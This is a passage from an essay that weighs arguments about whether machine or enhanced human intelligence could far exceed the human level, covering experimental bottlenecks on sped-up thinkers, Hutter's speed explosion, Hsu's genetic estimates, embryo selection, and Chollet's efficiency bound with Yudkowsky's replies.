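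| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 999 times |
| None | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/w, however fast the thinking becomes. In a project with 90 months of thinking and 10 months of waiting, the sped-up scientists finish the thinking in under three days, then wait ten months that seem to them like more than 800 years.

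Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, worked through a similar case for biology. Their imagined project takes 36 months, 24 of mental work and 12 of laboratory work. No technology can shorten three of the laboratory months, which go to processes such as cell growth. Speeding up the mental work alone by a factor of 100 cuts the project to 12.2 months, and a 1,000-fold speedup would save less than another week. If the mental work goes 100 times faster and the other nine laboratory months go 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, three of them fixed.

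Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took six years on average, and 73 per cent of that time went to mental work, so the proportions of the imagined project may have been about right. But "mental work" includes getting ethics approval and publishing the results, which involve a lot of waiting for other people. Seven of the eight thought that a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too optimistic. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a biologist who thought a thousand times faster would finish projects only a few times sooner, unless someone built much faster laboratories.

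The waiting share varies widely by field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up formal and theoretical subjects first, because researchers there can check results without waiting for experiments. In pure mathematics w is close to zero, so Aaronson's thousandfold figure may be nearly right.

The share can also change within a field. Faster thinkers could plan experiments more carefully, run more of them at once, and replace some with simulations. They could also learn more from existing data. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that physicists had everything they needed for special relativity by 1862, and that a sped-up Einstein could have found it 43 years earlier. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since some of the puzzles that pointed towards relativity came later. But theorists sometimes take decades to see what follows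 from known facts, and extra thinking would shorten those delays.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gets the same tenfold limit from a different cause. It considers the prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If about 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and 10 per cent is insight that has to come in sequence, because each breakthrough builds on the last, speeding up the routine part can make the whole at most ten times faster. This seriously limits the gains from copying, since a thousand Einsteins cannot have the second idea before one of them has had the first. It limits the gains from speed much less, because an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster reaches the first idea a thousand times sooner and can then start on the second.

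Pinker is right that speeding up thought a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, at least outside the most theoretical fields. But even a tenfold speed-up in science would fit a century of research into a decade.

### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked whether speeding minds up makes them more intelligent. He calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. One could happen without the other. Suppose computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. The designers keep getting faster until they reach physical limits, but nothing in this process makes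 them better at designing.

Hutter then imagines a virtual world of emulated people, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary humans watching from the real world, whom he calls outsiders. If the extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world evenly, including the insiders' clocks and colleagues, their lives seem the same to them as before. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down. The outsiders see the virtual society speed up until they can't follow it. Eventually they might see only something like random noise, and might not connect it with intelligence.

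If the extra computing power goes into more insiders instead, no individual gets faster or more intelligent. The society may invent things sooner, and someone might regard it as a single, more intelligent organism, as people sometimes regard an ant colony. Hutter doubts that this can continue without limit, and he sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more people take part.

Speeding up a thinker but not its surroundings is closest to Aaronson's case. The thinker has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information for each hour of its own thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. This is Pinker's point about experiments, from the perspective of the sped-up thinker.

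Chalmers disagreed with part of this in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He thought insiders probably would notice a speed explosion, because some processes around them would not have sped up. They could also notice better algorithms changing how they thought. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias, questioned the idea that outsiders would suddenly stop understanding. Farmers found it harder to follow life in industrial cities as change there got faster, but it never suddenly became impossible.

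Hutter's discussion also suggests a way to tell a faster mind from a better one. Outsiders could record the insiders and play the recording back in slow motion. If the recording showed an emulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster than he did, a good physicist could follow the slowed version as well as Einstein's colleagues followed him. A mind that thought much better at each step might still be baffling when slowed down.

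The two are hard to separate when there is a deadline. In a five-minute chess game, a player who thinks a thousand times faster has the equivalent of 83 hours, and will play far better moves. An opponent who sees only the moves can't tell whether they come from deeper understanding or more time. Hutter notes that many computer programs also give better answers when they run for longer, though in complicated situations they often stop improving before they reach the best answer.

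### How far the argument gets

If thinking is computation, Aaronson has a good case that speed and collective superintelligence are possible. The case is strongest for work that needs no experiments. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a superintelligence must do better in one year than a huge group of experts does in ten. On a problem that took only thought, the same number of emulated experts could do the ten years' work in under four days. If one of those ten years went on waiting for experiments, they would take just over a year and narrowly miss the standard.

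Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers might be enough even if human thinking is already close to the best possible. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. This requires a speed-up of about 160 million times rather than a thousand. The comparison also leaves out the project's physical work. The being could do the theory in a second, but it would still have to wait for the uranium and plutonium, which enormous factories spent years producing, and for the test explosions that von Neumann and his colleagues needed for the implosion design.

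It is unclear whether anyone could build the emulations. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, so emulating one mind at a thousand times human speed would require 10^18 to 10^19. Supercomputers first reached the lower figure in 2022. A simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person might need far more. Making copies only requires more computers, but making one mind faster requires hardware that completes each successive step sooner.

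There may also be little reason to try. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson quotes Pinker comparing the idea to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which break no law of physics but would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. Pinker sees no economic reason to duplicate a whole human. Aaronson does not expect AI to come from copying brains. He used emulation only as an example of something possible in principle, and he accepts that someone could grant his whole argument and still think superintelligence is thousands of years away.

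The argument also gives no reason to believe in quality superintelligence, because the emulation never has a thought that Einstein could not have had. In the follow-up, Aaronson proposes a stricter test in which memory and calculating speed don't count. To pass, a superintelligence would have to be to von Neumann "in understanding and insight as von Neumann was to an average person". A thousand fast copies of von Neumann would not pass, because each would understand only what he could. To show that something could pass, Aaronson needs a reason to think that evolution stopped well short of the best possible brain.

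## The case that human ability is far below the limit

Evolution built the human brain under restrictions that an engineer would not face. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Sotala, 2017) lists several. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, nerve signals travel slowly, and as a brain gains neurons, a larger share of its volume goes to the wiring between them. The channels that produce nerve signals are also somewhat unreliable. Lifespan is also a limit, since people spend about twenty years learning what earlier generations knew and may have only forty or fifty left to add to it.

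The biological limits on human intelligence are unrelated to how useful it would be to think better. Sotala argues that there is no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly the level human biology allows. Computers can also be much larger than brains, since they can fill a warehouse.

### What the restrictions cost

This is a good argument against the view that people are exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show how far below it they are. Evolution sometimes comes very close to a limit despite poor materials. The eye's night-vision cells can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. If brains are like eyes in this respect, removing the restrictions would improve them only a little.

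The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection would probably have shrunk it if the last few grams had brought no benefit. If the brain stopped growing because it needed too much energy, a slightly better one would still have been slightly more useful. But "useful" here means helping hunter-gatherers leave more descendants, which may have depended more on handling rivals than on anything like mathematics. The next improvement might also have helped very little. Sotala accepts that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along.

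Birds provide some evidence that the primate brain is not the best possible use of its materials. Crows and parrots have roughly twice as many neurons per gram of brain as monkeys do, and they solve some puzzles about as well as apes do, even though their brains are a small fraction of the size. No animal has ever had a brain built like a bird's and as large as ours.

Sotala cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, that large gains in thinking do not always require enormous increases in hardware. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees cannot learn the algebra that humans invented. Changes in the brain's design probably mattered too. Natural selection can change brain size quickly, so the evolution from apes to humans would have taken less time if size were the only difference. This comparison does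 not show that another such improvement is possible.

### The first species over the threshold

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes human dominance to a "modest advantage in general intelligence" that compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last. He later suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent biological species that could have started a technological civilisation. He thinks we filled that role because we got there first, and sees no reason to think we are especially well suited to it.

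The reasoning depends on culture changing much faster than genes. If our ancestors were slowly becoming more intelligent, and civilisation requires a certain level of intelligence, then technology would have advanced rapidly soon after they passed that level, long before evolution could raise their intelligence much further. The first computers came only about 12,000 years, or some 500 generations, after the first farms, so their builders had much the same brains as the first farmers.

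The dates do not fit this story perfectly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Humans may have been intelligent enough to farm long before then and lacked only a stable climate. If so, they could have been well above the threshold when civilisation began.

Even if Bostrom is right that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, it also doesn't follow that we are far from the maximum possible. The upper limit could be just above that minimum.

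### Signs of a ceiling among the most gifted

If the most gifted people were already near the upper limit, their abilities should bunch together just below it, as good students' scores do on an easy exam. Sotala looks for something like this in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people for decades. Researchers divided participants from the top 1 per cent of ability into quarters. Twenty per cent of the lowest quarter earned doctorates and 0.4 per cent got tenure at one of the top fifty American universities, compared with 32 per cent and 3 per cent of the highest quarter. The share holding a patent also rose with ability, from 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter to 7.5 per cent of the highest, and 19 per cent of a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level.

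So more ability keeps bringing more achievement, up to the highest levels anyone has measured. I would not give the tenure figures much weight, though, because universities have a fixed number of posts and a very small lead can win one. Patents are better evidence, since one inventor's patent does not usually prevent another's.

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), by the physicist Stephen Hsu, opens with the Nobel laureate Enrico Fermi telling his former student Herb Anderson that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than Anderson. The remark suggests that the most able people are not bunched together near a limit, although Fermi was talking about speed.

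### Adding up the genes

Hsu's paper estimates from human genetics alone how much room is left above the human range. He presents the argument for a general audience in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus, 2014). He starts from the finding that many genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. If only a few genes mattered, each would change IQ by many points and researchers would have found them easily, but the largest effects they had detected were below one point. Hsu estimates that perhaps 10,000 variants are relevant, with a wide margin of error, and that their effects roughly add together.

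The calculation is easiest in a simplified case. Suppose people differ at N places in the genome. At each place there are two versions, one slightly better for intelligence than the other. Both versions are equally common, and every place matters equally. A person has two copies of each place, so their genome is like 2N tosses of a coin:

- The average number of favourable copies is N.
- The standard deviation is √(2N × ½ × ½), which is √(N/2).
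- The most that anyone could have is 2N, which is N more than average.
- The perfect genome is therefore N / √(N/2) = √(2N) standard deviations above the average.

For N = 10,000, the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71, so the perfect genome is 141 standard deviations above average. These standard deviations measure only genetic differences, not those due to environment. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, each equals about 10.6 IQ points, and the perfect genome would be 1,500 points above average. Hsu gives rounder figures of about 100 ordinary standard deviations and more than 1,000 IQ points.

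This seems less absurd when we look at real people. If genes explained all of the difference, the most intelligent of 8 billion people, at 6.3 standard deviations above average, would have about 10,450 favourable copies, only 52 per cent of the maximum. A random mixture of thousands of small effects is nearly always close to half favourable, so nobody has ever been near the maximum.

The perfect genome is still far above average in the simplified model even when unfavourable versions are much less common than favourable ones. In the 2016 blog post *this is for pz meyers*, Hsu supposes that unfavourable versions might have a frequency of 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, the average person in the model has 2,000 unfavourable copies, and the perfect genome is 47 genetic standard deviations above average. With 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, and both versions equally common again, it is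 45 standard deviations above average.

### Maize and chickens

Breeders have pushed traits in plants and animals far outside their original range. In 1896, the chemist Cyril Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for its oil content. The 163 ears he started with contained about 4 to 6 per cent oil. After a hundred generations of breeding from the oiliest ears, the average was around 20 per cent. None of the original ears combined enough of the favourable variants to come close to this. Crossing the best plants in each generation brought those variants together, and new mutations probably helped.

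In his article, Hsu puts the largest such changes at 30 standard deviations and mentions that meat chickens have become more than four times larger since 1957. In his reply to critics, he uses the chickens as a precedent for what changing most of the unfavourable variants could do to human intelligence.

These experiments show that the best individual in a population can be a very poor guide to what the population's genes could produce. They also weaken the objection that effects stop adding up just outside the normal range. But 30 standard deviations is only about a fifth of 141, and oil content is much simpler than thinking.

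### Why the sum may fail for minds

The additive model may fail for a perfect genome even if it describes living people well. In the simplified case, nearly everyone alive has between 48 and 52 per cent of the favourable copies, and the perfect genome is 22 times as far from the average as the most gifted person. Almost any relationship looks linear over a narrow enough range. For example, variants that make neurons fire more readily might each be useful alone, but hundreds of them together could cause seizures.

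Side effects are a second problem. Fast-growing chickens suffer from leg and heart disorders, and breeders have to restrict the parent birds' food to keep them healthy enough to reproduce. The high-oil maize gives poor harvests. In MetaFilter's *Super Intelligent Humans are Coming*, a commenter on Hsu's article suggested that a variant that improves lateral thinking might make people worse at attending to detail. This is speculation, but it raises the question of why natural selection has not already spread the favourable variants to everyone. Perhaps each variant's effect is too small for selection to act on, in which case combining them might be safe. Or many of them may have harmful side effects, and then the perfect genome would combine thousands of those as well.

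Hsu's estimate also depends on what kind of trait intelligence is. Breeders can keep making chickens heavier for a long time, but running speed depends on bones, tendons and lungs that have to improve together. Racehorse breeders have selected for speed for centuries, with a lot of money at stake, yet Secretariat's 1973 Kentucky Derby record stood for more than fifty years. If intelligence is more like running speed than body weight, Hsu's estimate is probably much too high.

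The biologist PZ Myers, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), complains that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means. Hsu concedes in the Nautilus article that IQ scores may have no meaning in this range. He is confident only that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived, which could still be true even if the scores are meaningless. He imagines near-perfect recall, very fast calculation and the ability to follow several lines of thought at once.

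Even if only a tenth of the predicted gain were achieved, it would add 150 points, giving an IQ of 250, far above anyone alive. The best humans could be at the limit only if the additive model broke down just above their level. That could happen, but the breeding experiments give some reason to doubt it.

### Choosing among embryos

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a more cautious estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They considered parents who create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and implant the one with the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This follows if additive variants explain half the variance in IQ and the predictions account for all of them, because the additive genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people.

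| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |
| Every additive variant optimised | More than 100, less than 300 |

Larger batches help less and less. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 points, and choosing from a hundred adds only about 7 more. Repeating the selection works much better because each generation contains new combinations of genes. Ten human generations would take centuries, so Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells and breeding the next generation in the laboratory. Biologists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells.

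Their figures assume far better predictions than anyone had at the time. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best-scoring embryo would gain only about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. The last row of the table is more interesting, though, as an estimate of what is possible in principle. It allows for diminishing returns and is at most a fifth of the simple sum. The lower end of its range would be a person with an IQ of about 200, roughly level with the most intelligent person alive, and the upper end would be well beyond any human in history.

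Even that person would still have a brain limited by the size of the skull. A participant in Econlib's *Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky’s debate on the future of superintelligence* argues that adjusting only traits that already vary among people would take a mind past the human range. For example, intelligence varies with brain size, and multiplying the number of neurons by ten would go far beyond any observed brain. This is less convincing than the argument about genes, because the correlation between intelligence and brain size is modest, at 0.4 in the figures Sotala cites, and elephants have brains three times the size of ours.

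### What experts do in their heads

Sotala's main evidence comes from research on human expertise. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little information as possible, which actions will achieve one's goals. Drawing on work by the psychologist Gary Klein, he divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation.

One of Klein's cases shows how pattern recognition works. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire when he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known was there. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he worked out that the fire had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen, and that water had hardly affected it. He had noticed a mismatch with his past experience before he could explain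 what it was.

When experts meet something unfamiliar, they have to simulate it in their heads. Klein found that these simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, sets this limit. An economics professor predicted fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism using only three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange). Less expert people named two variables but ran no simulation, and their answers mostly followed their politics. Computer models can contain thousands of variables. Sotala concludes that a machine able to combine more causes in one flexible simulation could predict much better than people, perhaps with only a few more causes.

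He supports this with the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest on world events run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They broke each question into the possible causes of each outcome. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 0, they averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for other forecasters, and reached 0.07 in the second. Forecasters also did better when they worked in teams and shared information.

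The superforecasters' success shows how much room there was above ordinary forecasters, but they are people, so it doesn't show how much room there is above the best human forecasters. The scores suggest that the remaining room may be small. Someone who always gave the correct answer the same probability would score 0.37 by giving it 57 per cent, 0.25 by giving it 65 per cent and 0.07 by giving it 81 per cent. No forecaster can do better than 100 per cent, and part of the remaining gap is due to luck that no amount of thought would remove. The comparison is rough because the questions changed from year to year. A better mind might also show its advantage mostly on questions too hard for people to try.

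Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors in measuring the weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about twenty days. Predictions of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and get close to chance after three to five years. Nobody can work out how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Sotala thinks it is surely impossible to make one plan that allows for every contingency, as fictional masterminds do.

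But the existence of these limits does not mean that people are close to them. A chess master cannot plan a whole game from the first move either, but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position. How predictable a subject is also depends on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and software can now judge someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could predict how governments would react once such an event had happened.

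A better mind would still need feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists become very good because they find out whether they were right, while long experience helps stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts much less because they often don't find out. Sotala argues that a machine could get much of its feedback from existing records, by predicting what happened next and then checking. Chess players already learn this way when they guess a grandmaster's next move before looking it up. He also expects that machines with better memory and attention could learn from fewer examples, as gifted children do.

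Sotala's claims became more modest during peer review. In the first draft (Sotala 2016), he wrote that the limits of prediction hardly seemed to meaningfully limit what AI could do. In the revised paper, he claims only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence" despite those limits. His evidence supports only the weaker conclusion. Human experts are held back by how much they can keep in mind, and that limit comes from their brains, not from the problems they work on.

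### What a machine could have that a brain cannot

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. Only some of these would improve the thinking in each step.

| Advantage | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|
| Faster components and signals | Speed |
| Exact copies of a trained mind | Number |
| No sleep, fatigue or ageing | Speed and number |
| Copies that share what they learn | Number, perhaps quality |
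| Room for many more components | Quality, if the design can use them |
| Larger working memory | Quality |
| Fewer errors at each step | Quality, in long arguments |
| New specialised parts | Quality |
| Parts that designers can edit | Quality, through experiments |

Fast signals can also improve quality indirectly, by letting a larger mind work as a unit. A nerve signal travels at most about 60 centimetres in five milliseconds, while light travels 1,500 kilometres. Signal delays would therefore take up much of the working time of a brain the size of a house, but not of a computer that size.

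More memory helps only if the rest of the system can use it. Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a brain emulation would not let it hold more ideas in mind, because human working memory is not like computer memory. Differences in working memory between people may come from how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant. To expand working memory, someone would have to understand part of the mind well enough to redesign it.

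Accuracy is a simpler case. A thinker who makes an error in one step out of a hundred has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a 500-step argument without an error. If the rate is one error in ten thousand steps, the chance is 95 per cent. People get around this by writing things down and checking each other's work, but a mind that rarely made errors could follow much longer chains of reasoning by itself.

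New specialised parts might matter more. People recognise a face at once because a large part of the brain is devoted to vision, but they have to reason about eight-dimensional shapes slowly, using symbols. A machine could have a part that handles such shapes as directly as we see faces, and others for computer code or chemical reactions. Nobody knows how much this would help, because even the best mathematicians have had to use abilities that evolved for other purposes.

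Editing could turn these possibilities into improvements. Designers could copy a mind, change one part, give both versions the same tests and keep the better one. Each round could take hours, instead of the growing season that Hopkins and his successors needed, and designers could undo any change that caused harm. But they would need tests that show which version thinks better. Such tests are fairly easy to make for mathematics, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For political judgement, it might take years to find out which version was right.

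## The case that people are already close to the limit

Removing the brain's biological restrictions would achieve little if the best human thinking were already close to the best possible. Nobody in this debate claims that intelligence can grow forever, but they disagree about where the limit lies. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that machines will run into limits as people do, and that these need not be far above the human level. He conceded that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than those on a brain. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a limit supports the sceptic's case only if it is near the human level, and that he saw no reason to expect one there.

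Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence is complicated and that AI may hit bottlenecks and plateaus, but they point out that animal intelligence is complicated too, and people still far outdo chimpanzees.

Walsh and Yampolskiy can both be right, because we can know that a limit exists without knowing how high it is. Sceptics need evidence that people are just below it, and they have looked for that evidence in how efficiently people learn, the physics of the brain, and how much the results of people's efforts depend on chance.

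### How much anyone can learn from the evidence

The argument about learning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By this definition, if two people with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a card game, one after ten games and the other after a hundred, the first is more intelligent.

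In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet concluded from this that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*. Chollet compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since polishing a nearly round ball hardly changes it. He added that smart people are not quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have more speed, working memory and recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools.

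A bent coin shows why there has to be such a bound. Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time and a learner has to discover this by watching. After 200 flips, the share of heads will typically be about 3 percentage points away from the true figure, because √(0.73 × 0.27 / 200) is about 0.03. The flips contain no further information about the coin, so a genius who started with no other knowledge could not reliably do better. A very simple method already gets about this far. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next flip at:

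(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule is already close to the best possible way to learn how often a coin lands heads.

Yudkowsky used the same rule to make a different point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which responds to an essay by Chollet. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Suppose the flips go heads, tails, tails, repeating forever. The estimate from Laplace's rule settles at a one-third chance of heads for every flip. Someone betting by the rule would end up always choosing tails and would be right two-thirds of the time. A person who looked at the sequence would soon predict every flip correctly.

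So a learner can be almost perfect at finding one kind of pattern and incapable of finding another. People might also be close to the bound for patterns they can see and far from it for the rest. They would have trouble noticing, because a pattern they can't see looks random to them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same observation in questioning whether people are truly general. Its example, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who "is not objectively good at chess" and is good only by human standards. The paper uses the example to attack the idea of "artificial general intelligence". The example is also a problem for the view that people are near the limit, because a player of Carlsen's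 strength would have looked close to perfect before chess computers existed.

### Where people stand on that scale

The usual evidence that people learn efficiently is that machines need far more practice or data. OpenAI trained a program called Five to play the video game Dota 2, and *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) puts its practice at 45,000 years of game time, while professional players need less than ten years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, while the leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

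These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the machines, because a child also learns from seeing and touching things and is born with a brain that evolution has adapted to the world. The larger problem is that they measure how far present machines are from people, not how far people are from the bound. Even if a machine needs 50,000 times as much text as a person, an ideal learner might need only a thousandth of what the person does.

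Chollet's own test has the same weakness, because a human lead over machines does not show how close people are to the best possible. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for changing coloured grids from a few examples. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to the 2026 posts, Towell accepts as evidence for Chollet that people score about 85 per cent and AI systems much less. That gap has closed on the original puzzles, where the ARC Prize Foundation reported 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The machine had far more training than any person, so its score does not show that it learns more efficiently.

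Psychologists have measured that distance directly in a few simple cases where they can calculate the best possible answer, and some results favour Chollet. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge using both sight and touch, and found that people combined the two senses in very nearly the statistically optimal way.

People do much worse when they have to reason about evidence consciously. In an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag of poker chips is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70 to 80 per cent. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by the same amount, so four extra reds make the odds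 (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a chance of 97 per cent. Edwards concluded in 1968 that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have. By Chollet's definition, that is a conversion ratio between a fifth and a half.

This fits a mind whose senses are near the bound and whose deliberate reasoning is some way below it. The evidence is thin because nobody can calculate the ideal way to learn chemistry or write a novel, and because Edwards's subjects were ordinary people, not people of von Neumann's ability. No comparable measurement shows that gifted scientists are near the bound in their work.

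### Whether tools make up the difference

Anyone who has taken a semester of statistics can work out the 97 per cent answer to the poker-chip problem with a pencil. Chollet could therefore say that tools remove this shortfall, just as a notebook makes up for a poor memory and a computer for slow arithmetic.

Towell thinks this is the weakest part of Chollet's case. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. If a pattern depends on all 500 together and does not show up in any small group of them, writing them down does not help. His example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of hundreds or thousands of smaller units, and its shape depends on how they all affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers tried for decades to predict these shapes from the sequence of units, with limited success, before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold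 did it well for most proteins.

To illustrate Towell's point about patterns, suppose a light depends on 20 switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who records the light and only 19 of the switches over thousands of random trials will find no connection, because the unrecorded switch reverses the result half the time. The connection appears only when all 20 are considered together. A person could still find this rule by guessing that it involved counting, but a messier rule might not be simple enough to guess.

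Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of their tools. But if human ability includes whatever people can do with the help of AI, a superintelligence would also count as a human tool, and people who owned one would be near the limit by definition. To be interesting, the claim has to be about people with tools that do not do the thinking for them, and AlphaFold is good evidence against that version.

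### Why the most gifted people do not stand out more

Chollet had argued against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, for reasons that fit the later posts fairly well. He held that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a language of a few thousand words and very little to learn. He argued that a better brain would not achieve much more, because the environment holds people back more than their brains do.

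Chollet drew his evidence from the careers of very intelligent people. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he says there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet estimates that 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

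The argument leaves out how many people there are at each level. On the bell curve, about 700 million people have an IQ between 120 and 140, which is 14,000 for each of Chollet's 50,000 people above 170. Even if someone above 170 were a thousand times likelier to make a great discovery, there would still be 14 great discoverers between 120 and 140 for each one above 170. So we should expect to find famous scientists with scores in the 120s even if intelligence mattered enormously. The study of gifted children that Sotala cites is also evidence against Chollet's argument, because patents kept rising with ability.

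Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's article that differences among people reveal little about the limits of intelligence. Von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. Nor could he have had complicated mental machinery that others lack, because an ability that depends on many genes working together can only evolve if nearly everyone has those genes. People therefore share the same basic design, with small variations. If the best chimpanzees had judged the limits of thought from the differences among chimpanzees, they would have wrongly concluded that nothing could walk on the Moon.

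He also asks why each of Chollet's premises would not prove that people cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also live in an environment that limits them, and their brains would also have trouble coordinating smarter parts. This test refutes any argument that would apply equally to every species, which includes most of what Chollet says about context. It does not refute the 2026 remark, because people could be close to the bound on learning even if chimpanzees are far from it.

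Yudkowsky grants that adapting to a new body, such as an octopus's, takes some experience, but not necessarily a lot. A mind that learned to control eight arms in three days would have lost very little.

Chollet's essay also treated civilisation as the real source of intelligence, with individual brains as its parts. Yudkowsky mentions a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong young players. This shows that a crowd does not always think better than its best member, though the crowd chose its moves by voting, which is probably not the best way to combine their knowledge.

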